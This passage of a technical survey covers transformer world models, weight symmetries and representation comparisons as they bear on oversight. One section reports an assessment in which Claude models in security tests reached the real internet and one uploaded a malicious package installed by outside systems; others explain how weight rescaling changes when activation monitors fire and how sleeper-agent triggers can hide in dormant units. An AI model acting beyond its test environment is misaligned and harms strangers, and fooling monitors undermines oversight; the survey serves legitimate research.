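These transformers were tiny, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues went further on both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six open language models 20,000-token sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Given enough of a sequence, the models predicted its next letters well, and linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes,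 the activations contained more information about the belief state than the true next-token probabilities did.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief state, and the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. But a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next token, and that information alone might explain the shift. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions, which would matter for telling A from B.

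A model may also track several things separately. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two interacting agents and found each agent's belief state in its own part of the residual stream ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Replacing one agent's belief state moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief state, though this didn't work for every process they tried. Storing the belief states separately takes fewer dimensions. If the first agent has three hidden states, the second has three, and the second can take three actions, a joint description needs up to 26 dimensions and a separate one only 10.

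Storing separate beliefs instead of a joint one saves space, but it loses information unless the separate beliefs determine the joint one. If two coins each have a 50% chance of heads, a model that stored only those two probabilities couldn't distinguish coins that always land the same way from coins that land independently. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers start with separate representations even when the process doesn't divide neatly into separate parts, and recover the lost information only gradually.

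### Testing whether a model merges the right histories

A tester can also compare a model's behavior after different histories, without looking inside the model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two tests on the Myhill–Nerode idea. In the *compression* test, two histories lead to the same true state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, they lead to different states, so the model should accept some continuations after only one of them. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, which is 0.01 in the main results.

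A model can pass a test of single moves without tracking the state of the game. In one variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at the *boundary* between two states, the shortest sequences of moves that are legal from one state but not the other.

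The transformers in this study were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The rides followed shortest paths, noisy shortest paths, or random walks. A state here consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

| Training rides | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
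|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that it makes. All three models look excellent in the first two columns, but even the random-walk model passed the compression test only half the time, so it often treated one state as two. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its rides, they got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced the taxi to take the legal turn the model rated least likely 75% of the time, 51% of the random-walk model's rides remained valid, but none of the other two models' rides did.

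They concluded that the models were far from recovering the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) show in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this conclusion was too strong for the random-walk model. They found an accurate map in the model's activations, and moving the taxi's encoded position changed the model's behaviour accordingly. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test.

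The failures came later in the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the two routes still decoded to the same intersection 99.8% of the time. The model represents thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of a small subspace. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the current position weakens and other intersections interfere with it.

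The two groups disagree partly because they used different standards for when two states are the same. Vafa and colleagues required the same continuations, while Beckmann and colleagues looked for the same decoded intersection. Two sets of activations can decode to the same intersection and still differ in ways that affect a later turn, so both results can be right. An overseer can trust the probe to show where the model places the taxi, but should test whole rides to find out whether the taxi will stay on real streets.

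A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested how models generalise. It assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of a game, trained a model further on a few labelled examples, and checked whether the model gave matching labels to histories that led to the same state. On Othello, models tended to group different boards that had the same legal next moves. A model trained to reconstruct the whole board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Grouping boards by their legal next moves is a much coarser standard than Myhill–Nerode, because it compares boards only one move ahead.

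Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version in the taxi model. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar but distinct representations, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's was 48.1°. The similarity is somewhat useful, because when the model mistakes one of these intersections for another, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

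Changing the training objective can change which states a model merges. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a model to predict several tokens ahead makes it represent histories more similarly when they lead to the same later token. But sharing one later token is a much weaker condition than sharing a whole future. The paper also shows that this training can strengthen transitions to states the model never saw in training, just because those states lead to the same token.

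A tester may also search for failures deliberately. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) played legal chess moves chosen to make a model reply with an illegal one. All 24 of their models failed at least sometimes. The strongest attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against one model trained on 10 million random games. When the attack's moves were replaced with the model's own preferred moves, with any illegal ones corrected, the model made an illegal reply in only 17.2% of games. They also trained probes to read the board from the activations, and found that in most of the models the board the probes read had no causal role in the next move.

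### How more readings leave fewer harmless changes

All these standards say which readings of a system must agree. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, turns this into a definition, as part of a proposal for *energy-structured causal models*. In these models, an encoder $f$ turns inputs into internal variables, and an energy function $E$ gives low values to the combinations that the model's mechanisms favour. Write $M$ for the pair of $f$ and $E$, and let $H$ be a list of readings that one can take from it. The gauge group of $H$ contains every transformation $\gamma$ that leaves all of these readings unchanged:

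$$\mathcal{G}(H) = \{\gamma \mid r(\gamma M) = r(M) \text{ for every reading } r \in H\}$$

Each new reading adds a condition, so the group can only shrink or stay the same. For example, swapping states A and B preserves next-token probabilities, but adding a reading of the token after next rules out the swap.

Thomas is mainly interested in adding causal readings, which give the model's predictions after an intervention, to observational readings, which give its predictions without one. Suppose that in one version of a household robot's world model, a switch controls a lamp, and in another version, the lamp controls the switch. Both predict that the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on, so no observational reading distinguishes them. If someone forces the switch off, however, the first version predicts that the lamp goes out, and the second predicts that it stays as it was. Replacing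 the first version with the second, or the reverse, would therefore be a serious error for a robot that has to turn off the lamp, even though the observational standard treats the change as harmless.

The general result follows from the definition, but Thomas's ranking of readings seems partly backwards. It gives absolute energies a larger gauge group than their rates of change. Adding 5 to every energy changes the absolute energies but not their rates of change, so the rates of change should have the larger group, as Thomas's own list of surviving transformations implies. The group is certain to shrink only when one adds a reading to the list, not when one replaces a reading with another. Thomas also leaves experiments to future work. As with epistemic definitions of symmetry, a "harmless" change here is one that doesn't affect the chosen readings, so someone still has to justify choosing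 those readings.

### Simulated or real

A recent case shows how much can depend on this choice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each task was to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

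A simulated internet and the real one can be equivalent for the narrow purpose of retrieving the secret, because the same commands work on both. Anthropic found five places where the model encountered signs of the real internet and wrote in its reasoning that its next step would work either way. None of these occurred while it was considering a harmful action. If two states count as one whenever they share the same best next step for the task, "simulated" and "real" may count as one state. The difference still matters to an overseer, because commands that are only an exercise in a simulation can be an attack on strangers on the real internet.

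Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload, with altered evidence. When there were signs that the internet was real, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. A tester who had tried only the weaker signs might have concluded that the difference between simulated and real had no effect on what the model did.

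None of this shows how the model represented the two possibilities. Anthropic warns that written reasoning can leave things out, and its tools for reading activations gave only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The model may have had one internal state for both possibilities, or two states that usually led to the same action. This matters for oversight because a monitor that reads activations can detect that a model is treating its surroundings as real only if the model's activations are different when it does so.

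## Listing the changes of weights that leave a network's function intact

Suppose an overseer treats two networks as the same if their outputs, computed without rounding, match on every possible input. Mathematicians can then prove that certain changes of weights meet this standard without knowing what the network has learned. In most of these proofs, one part of the network changes its output, and the part that receives it changes to compensate.

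Zhao and colleagues give a general rule for a layer of *hidden units*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Let the layer compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ contains the incoming weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_2$ contains the outgoing weights. Suppose that multiplying by a matrix $g$ before $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying by some matrix $\rho(g)$ after it:

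$$\sigma(gz) = \rho(g)\,\sigma(z)$$

Suppose two successive layers compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, and $g$ is an invertible matrix for which some invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ satisfies $\sigma(gz) = \rho(g)\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. Then replacing $W_1$ with $gW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2\,\rho(g)^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged. If $\sigma$ were the identity, any invertible $g$ would work. The usual nonlinear functions act on each unit separately, which rules out most matrices.

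### Reordering, rescaling and flipping hidden units

Swapping hidden units within a layer leaves the network's function unchanged as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 3 units has 6 orderings, and a layer of 10 has 3,628,800. So an overseer can't assume that unit 17 does the same job in two networks, even if the networks compute the same function.

The function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying by a positive number $c$ before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by $c$ after it. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and offset by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. With $c = 10$, for example,

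$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10)$$

At $x = 2$ both sides equal 9, but the hidden unit is 3 on the left and 30 on the right. A monitor that sounds an alarm whenever this unit exceeds 10 would do so on the left when $x$ is above 5.5, and on the right when $x$ is above 1. For every $x$ in between, only the network on the right sets off the alarm, even though both compute the same function. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the monitor. As Kim mentions, engineers rescale adjacent layers to even out the sizes of their weights before rounding them.

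Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function intact only if the factor is positive. With $z = 3$, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is 0 but $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is −3. One can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit but can't rescale them, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ but $\tanh(2z)$ is not $2\tanh(z)$. A layer of $n$ tanh units has $2^n$ combinations of flips and $n!$ orderings, so three units have 48 equivalent versions.

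Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that generally allows only reordering of units. Llama-style models use SwiGLU, in which each unit multiplies two numbers, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and a "down" matrix takes the product as input. Kim points out that multiplying the up weights by $c$ and dividing the down weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, provided the gate stays fixed.

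### Changes inside an attention head

An attention head has much more freedom, because some of its matrices multiply each other with no nonlinear function in between. At each position in a text, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x$ by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The score that position $m$ gives to position $n$ is the dot product of $m$'s query and $n$'s key:

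$$s_{mn} = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)^\top = x_m\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_n^\top$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the head takes a weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, writes the result back to the residual stream.

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. So for any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q G$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (G^{-1})^\top$ leaves the scores unchanged, because the new product $W_Q G G^{-1} W_K^\top$ equals the original. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) have a score of 3 + 8 = 11. One choice of $G$ turns them into (1, 3) and (−1, 4), which have a score of −1 + 12 = 11.

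The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. Multiplying the values by a matrix before or after averaging them gives the same result, so replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1} W_O$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $M$. Reordering the heads also leaves it unchanged, because the layer adds up their contributions.

If a query has $D$ entries, $G$ contains $D^2$ numbers that one can choose almost freely. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates the fraction of attention weights that this freedom makes redundant. In the usual design, where $H$ heads split the width of the residual stream between them, the fraction is $1/(2H)$, which is half the weights for a single full-width head and about 4% for twelve heads.

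Morrow shows that if a head adds a *bias*, or offset, to its queries, that bias has to change along with $W_Q$. A bias on the keys has no effect in a plain attention head, because it adds the same amount to every score that softmax compares. A bias on the values does have an effect, but changing the layer's output bias could produce the same effect. Morrow trained small language models on Shakespeare and found that the gradients of the key biases were numerically zero throughout training, whichever method was used.

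### What rotary position embeddings rule out

Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) to keep track of word order. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position in the text, with a different rate for each pair. The score then includes a rotation $R_{m-n}$ that depends on the distance between the two positions:

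$$s_{mn} = x_m\, W_Q\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^\top\, x_n^\top$$

The matrices $G$ and $G^{-1}$ now have a rotation between them, so they cancel only if $G R_{m-n} = R_{m-n} G$ for every distance. Most matrices don't satisfy this condition. Take the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) again, and suppose the distance between them rotates the key by 90° to (−4, 3). Its score with the original query is now 2. The altered key (−1, 4) rotates to (−4, −1), and its score with the altered query (1, 3) is −7.

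The surviving changes rotate and scale each pair of entries as a unit. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or $D$ in total instead of $D^2$ (64 instead of 4,096 for a head of size 64). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that $D$ is a minimum, because more changes survive if several pairs rotate at the same rate. RoPE doesn't change the values, so all the freedom in $W_V$ and $W_O$ remains. But a key bias does matter in a model with RoPE, because the rotation makes the bias's contribution to the score depend on position.

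Sharing keys between heads reduces the freedom further. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads use one set of keys, so those heads have to change together. Morrow's example is Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Grouping alone cuts the query-key freedom in each layer from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072, and adding RoPE cuts it to 1,024.

### Rotating the whole residual stream

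The changes so far can alter a head's queries, keys and values, but not what the head writes to the residual stream. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) therefore distinguishes redundancy in "head space" from redundancy in "model space", the space of residual-stream vectors.

To rotate the stream by a matrix $Q$, one multiplies every matrix that writes to it by $Q$ and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation. Whether this preserves the network's function also depends on normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before each layer reads it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This number depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating.

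The other common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1). Rotating (3, 4) gives (5, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1). The adjusted weights would preserve the network's function if they received (0.2, 1.4), which is the same rotation applied to (−1, 1), so the symmetry fails. The subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and only rotations that leave this direction unchanged remain symmetries.

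Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the full rotation symmetry holds strictly for RMSNorm, while a model with LayerNorm has to be rewritten first. One way to do this is to build LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. Even with RMSNorm, most models multiply the normalised entries by learned factors, so an engineer has to merge these factors into the next layer's weights before rotating anything. After that, a single rotation changes every vector in the stream, which affects any probe that reads them.

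### What a "complete" list covers

Have we found all the symmetries? Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, claim that for standard multi-head attention the group is exactly

$$G_{\max} = \big(GL(d_k)^h \times GL(d_v)^h\big) \rtimes S_h$$

Here $GL(d_k)$ is the group of invertible $d_k \times d_k$ matrices. Each of the $h$ heads has one matrix from $GL(d_k)$ that transforms its queries and keys, and one from $GL(d_v)$ that transforms its values and output. $S_h$ is the group of permutations of the heads. With RoPE, the query-key matrices must also commute with the rotations.

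The claim requires the matrices to have full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. It also requires the heads to satisfy "head-wise attention controllability", which roughly means that suitable inputs can steer each head's attention separately.

It is easy to check how much redundancy this implies. A model with 110 million parameters might have 12 layers of 12 heads, each of size 64. Each head has one free 64 × 64 matrix for queries and keys and another for values and output, so the total is

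$$12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$$

dimensions, or about 1% of the parameters. Morrow's formula gives the same number, since the model has 28,311,552 attention weights and 1/24 of them are redundant. With RoPE the total would be 599,040.

Wang and Wang also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Weight changes in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes outside it produced large errors. This is good evidence that the listed symmetries are real, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. No experiment can try every change outside the group, so completeness depends on the proof.

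Tran and colleagues derive the same groups for a single attention layer, with and without RoPE, under conditions that are easier to interpret. For plain attention, all the matrices must have full rank, and no two heads may have the same product $W_Q W_K^\top$. Two such heads would always attend to the same positions, so only the sum of their contributions would affect the output, and moving part of one head's contribution to the other would leave the layer's function intact. Almost all weight settings satisfy these conditions.

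"Complete" here means complete for the attention weights. Wang and Wang describe the symmetry group of a whole model as the product of its layers' groups, but this product can't include every change of weights that preserves a transformer's function. In a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), they describe the result as a characterisation of "head-wise" symmetries, which don't change the feed-forward weights. The table shows what the result includes for a model of the size above, with a residual stream 768 wide, 3,072 feed-forward units in each layer, and biases.

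| Change | Freedom | In Wang and Wang's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 589,824 dimensions | Yes |
| Value and output matrices | 589,824 dimensions | Yes |
| Order of the heads | 479,001,600 orderings per layer | Yes |
| Order of the feed-forward units | 3,072! orderings per layer | No |
| Key biases, without RoPE | 9,216 dimensions | No |
| Moving value biases into the output bias | 9,216 dimensions | No |
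| Rotating the residual stream, with RMSNorm | 294,528 dimensions | No |

Residual-stream rotations don't fit into a product of separate groups for each layer, because every layer has to use the same rotation. Zhao and colleagues describe a related result by Henry and colleagues (2025) for stacks of simplified attention layers without softmax, where one can multiply one layer's values by an invertible matrix and compensate in the next layer's queries and keys. In an ordinary transformer, every later layer reads the same stream, so a compensating change has to reach all of them. Tran and colleagues say they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. An overseer who has factored out all the known symmetries may therefore still count one state as two.

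### When the function determines the weights

Researchers call a network's weights *identifiable* if its function determines them up to a stated group of symmetries. The ReLU example shows why one might expect weights to be identifiable. The graph of $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is flat until $x = 0.5$ and then has a slope of 6, so anyone who sees it can read off the position of the bend and the change in slope. They can't tell whether the 6 came from 3 × 2 or 0.3 × 20, but those choices differ only by a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

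Hector Sussmann proved the classic result of this kind in 1992, for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks compute the same function, reordering units and flipping signs can turn one into the other. The theorem excludes networks with redundant units, such as a unit whose output is unused, a unit whose value never changes, or two units that are identical up to sign. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the idea to deeper tanh networks.

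ReLU networks are harder to analyze. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, some weights are determined by the network's function, up to reordering neurons and positive rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proved the same for networks in which every layer is wider than the input. In both cases, these weights form a set of *positive measure*, so a random choice of weights has a nonzero chance of landing in it, which is a much weaker guarantee than one that covers almost all weights.

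The guarantee can't be strengthened to "almost all" for deep ReLU networks in general, because some of them have *hidden symmetries*, changes that preserve the function but aren't reorderings or rescalings. For example, consider a unit in the second hidden layer that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1)$$

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one never receives more than −1. It therefore always returns 0, and its outgoing weight can be anything. The unit stays dead even if the −1s change slightly, so this isn't a rare coincidence. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often networks have no hidden symmetries. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, that probability rises with the width of the input and the layers and falls with depth.

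Mathematicians are still working out exactly when ReLU networks are identifiable. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with an example showing that two technical conditions on the network do not guarantee identifiability. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) comes closer to an overseer's situation by giving conditions under which two networks that agree on a limited region of inputs must have the same weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. But the theorem applies only to networks that satisfy those conditions, and sampling cannot establish that two networks agree on a whole region, because the region contains infinitely many points.

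### Points with extra freedom

Even where the known symmetries account for every function-preserving change at almost all weights, some exceptional weights allow others. The simplest example is a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $abx$. If the correct product $ab$ is 6, the solutions form a curve through points such as (2, 3) and (1, 6), and multiplying $a$ by $c$ while dividing $b$ by $c$ moves along it. If the correct product is 0, then (0, 0) is a solution. Rescaling does not move this point, but either weight can be changed to any value without changing the output, as long as the other stays at 0.

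*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models with such points. It measures the freedom near a solution with the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$. The volume of nearby weights whose error exceeds the solution's by less than $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A weight that the data determine in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, and a direction in which the error doesn't change adds nothing. So $2\lambda$ is a sort of effective number of parameters.

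Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculate $\lambda$ for the queries and keys of one attention head while everything else stays fixed. The head learns to imitate a "teacher" whose product $W_Q W_K^\top$ has rank $r$, the number of independent directions it uses. Let the head have size $k$ and the stream have width $d$. If $r = k$, the symmetry accounts for all the freedom, and

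$$\lambda = \frac{2dk - k^2}{2}$$

This is half of what remains after subtracting the $k^2$ redundant dimensions from the number of weights. For $d = 768$ and $k = 64$, it is 47,104.

Suppose the rank $r$ is less than $k$, say 60, so the head has four directions it doesn't need. At the solution that Varadarajan and colleagues analyse, the unneeded weights are zero, and the symmetry moves the weights in only 4,080 dimensions instead of 4,096. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that researchers use to measure curvature, shows no curvature in a further 5,664 directions, but they aren't really flat. In the two-weight example, the error near (0, 0) is proportional to $(ab)^2$, which has no second-order part but still rises when both weights move away from zero.

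The exact value of $\lambda$ here is 45,694. Subtracting 4,096 from the number of weights and halving would give 47,104, which is too high. Subtracting the number of directions in which the Hessian shows no curvature instead would give 44,280, which is too low. Varadarajan and colleagues haven't tested their formula experimentally, and it doesn't cover solutions in which the unneeded weights are nonzero and cancel out. But it shows that counting a network's redundancy requires knowing the values of its weights as well as its architecture.

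### Symmetries of the data, not the network

Other changes preserve the output only on certain inputs. Suppose a network contains a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$, and every test input is below 5. The unit is always zero in the tests, so changing its outgoing weight from 1 to 100 doesn't affect the test outputs. But for an input of 7, the change raises the unit's contribution from 2 to 200. A sleeper agent could work this way, with units that stay at zero until the trigger appears.

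Zhao and colleagues call a change of this kind a *data-dependent* symmetry. A network usually has many of them. If it has a million weights and one output, matching the original's output on 10,000 test inputs imposes only 10,000 equations, which generally leaves 990,000 directions in which the weights can move.

Zhao and colleagues also consider changes that preserve the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, but not the network's function. Some networks learn to represent inputs as vectors, and their loss depends only on the dot products between those vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes the network's output but leaves the loss the same on every input.

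### Checking a symmetry numerically

An engineer who has derived a symmetry on paper should still test the code that applies it. Kim's procedure is to run the original and changed networks on a set of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and record the largest difference in any logit:

$$\delta = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert z_{\text{original}}(x) - z_{\text{changed}}(x) \rVert_\infty$$

Kim also counts how often the top prediction changes. This test is less sensitive because the logits can change a lot without changing which one is largest. If the outputs don't match, Kim treats the rest of the comparison as invalid, since any later difference might come from a change in the function.

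Even a true symmetry gives a small nonzero $\delta$ because computers round numbers. Repeating the test in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, can distinguish rounding from a real error. If the symmetry is true, $\delta$ should shrink enormously, but if it is false, $\delta$ will barely change.

False symmetries often come from overlooking a nonlinear function. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to round, explains why one can't absorb a rotation into the weights before a SwiGLU gate. The gate acts on each entry separately, whereas a rotation mixes them. The same problem occurs with ReLU. For example, rotating (3, −4) by 90° gives (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. But applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which rotates to (0, 3).

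The choice of test inputs matters too. A prompt with only one token can't reveal a mistake in the queries and keys, because softmax over a single score always gives 1. Longer prompts would expose the false RoPE symmetry that turned a score of 2 into −7, as well as a failure to transform the query biases. But passing the test isn't proof, because a unit like $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$ may output zero on every prompt tried, which would hide any error in its outgoing weights.

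## Comparing representations without being misled by coordinates

A list of symmetries helps an overseer only if comparisons between networks take it into account, and many common comparisons don't. One of these is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. The invertible map from $(x, y)$ to $(u, v) = (x+y, y)$ turns these vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The network can still compute the same function if its next step changes to match. If that step computed the score $2x+3y$ from the old coordinates, it can compute the same score as $2u+v$ from the new ones. The second vector, for example, scores 3 both as (0, 1) in the old coordinates and as (1, 1) in the new ones.

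Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in trained networks by applying an invertible map to a hidden representation and adjusting the classifier to compensate. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the cosine between the representations of two inputs changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72. Cain concludes that 28% of neighbours changed, but a ratio of 0.72 means that roughly eight of the ten were shared, which suggests a figure nearer 16%. In a network that classifies small photographs, a map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of inputs a different nearest neighbour.

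Cain chose these maps by hand and inserted them where only a linear map reads the representation. A transformer's residual stream can be transformed in fewer ways without changing what the model does. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the stream's symmetries as rotations and a scaling of every vector by the same number, and neither changes a cosine. So cosines in the stream are probably safer than Cain's experiments suggest. This does not hold for cosines between queries, keys or values, because many other invertible maps can change those vectors without changing what the attention head does.

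### What the common measures ignore

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole representations. For each network, it subtracts the average vector from the inputs' representations and tabulates the dot product between every pair. It then scores how well the two networks' tables match, with 1 for a perfect match. Rotations don't affect the score because they preserve dot products, and uniform scaling cancels out. Other invertible maps can change the score. If four inputs have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the map from the cosine example gives a CKA of 0.80 between the old and new versions. Cain's remark that methods such as CKA tend to be more stable under invertible maps is therefore only loosely true.

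*Procrustes distance* is the gap that remains after rotating one set of vectors to lie as close as possible to another. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, built a version for ReLU layers, where the exact symmetries are reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors. It scales every unit's activations to the same size, then looks for the best reordering. They compared 32 pairs of small image classifiers trained from different random seeds. At the third layer, the average similarity was 0.77 when they allowed rotations and 0.62 when they allowed only reordering and rescaling. The measured similarity of two layers therefore depends on which transformations the comparison allows.

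*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds linear functions of the two representations that correlate as strongly as possible. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change which linear functions are available, so it doesn't change the score.

| Measure | Reordering or rotating | Scaling all entries equally | Scaling entries separately | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
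| Cosine, same map on both vectors | No change | No change | Changes | Changes |
| CKA | No change | No change | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | No change | Changes, unless one normalises first | Changes | Changes |
| ReLU version of Procrustes | No change for reordering, changes for rotation | No change | No change, if the factors are positive | Changes |
| CCA | No change | No change | No change | No change |

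A similarity measure should ignore only the changes that preserve the network's function at the layer being compared. A measure that ignores more can report a match between networks that have learned different things. Suppose an overseer records two networks' representations of the same 500 inputs, each a vector with 4,096 entries. Unless the 500 vectors in one of the networks happen to be linearly dependent, some invertible linear map takes one set exactly to the other, whatever the networks have learned. CCA ignores such maps, so it would report a perfect match between almost any two networks.

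### Invariants, canonical forms and alignment

An overseer who knows the symmetries can also remove their effects before comparing networks, by computing invariants, putting each network into a canonical form, or aligning one network to another.

In an attention head, the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$ are invariants. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* proposes reformulating transformers to work with such quantities from the start. The paper presents a mathematical framework without experiments, and the proposal has drawbacks. For a head of size 64 in a stream 768 wide, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain 98,304 numbers, while their product contains 589,824. Training the product directly also requires a constraint to keep its rank at or below 64. With rotary position embeddings, one product isn't enough, because the rotation between the two matrices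 depends on the distance between tokens.

The paper counts only a shared rotation of queries and keys as a symmetry, leaving out the other invertible changes that preserve the query-key product. In a head of size 64, rotations account for 2,016 of the 4,096 redundant dimensions, so factoring out only rotations would still leave many descriptions of the same state.

The paper also suggests representing a text by the dot products between its tokens' residual-stream vectors, which rotations leave unchanged. This can go wrong in a single network, because rotating the stream preserves the function only if the weights rotate too. Suppose the two tokens of one text have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of another have (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are identical, so an overseer who compared only those would count the two states as one, even though a readout of the first entry gives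 1 and 0 for the first text and 0 and −1 for the second.

A *canonical form* is a chosen representative of each equivalence class, and choosing it is what physicists call *gauge fixing*. For a ReLU unit, Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, chooses the version whose incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. Take the two versions of one function from the previous section, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10)$. The incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 6 in both, so balancing either version gives approximately

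$$2.449\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2.449x - 1.225)$$

A monitor that read the balanced unit would respond to both networks at the same inputs.

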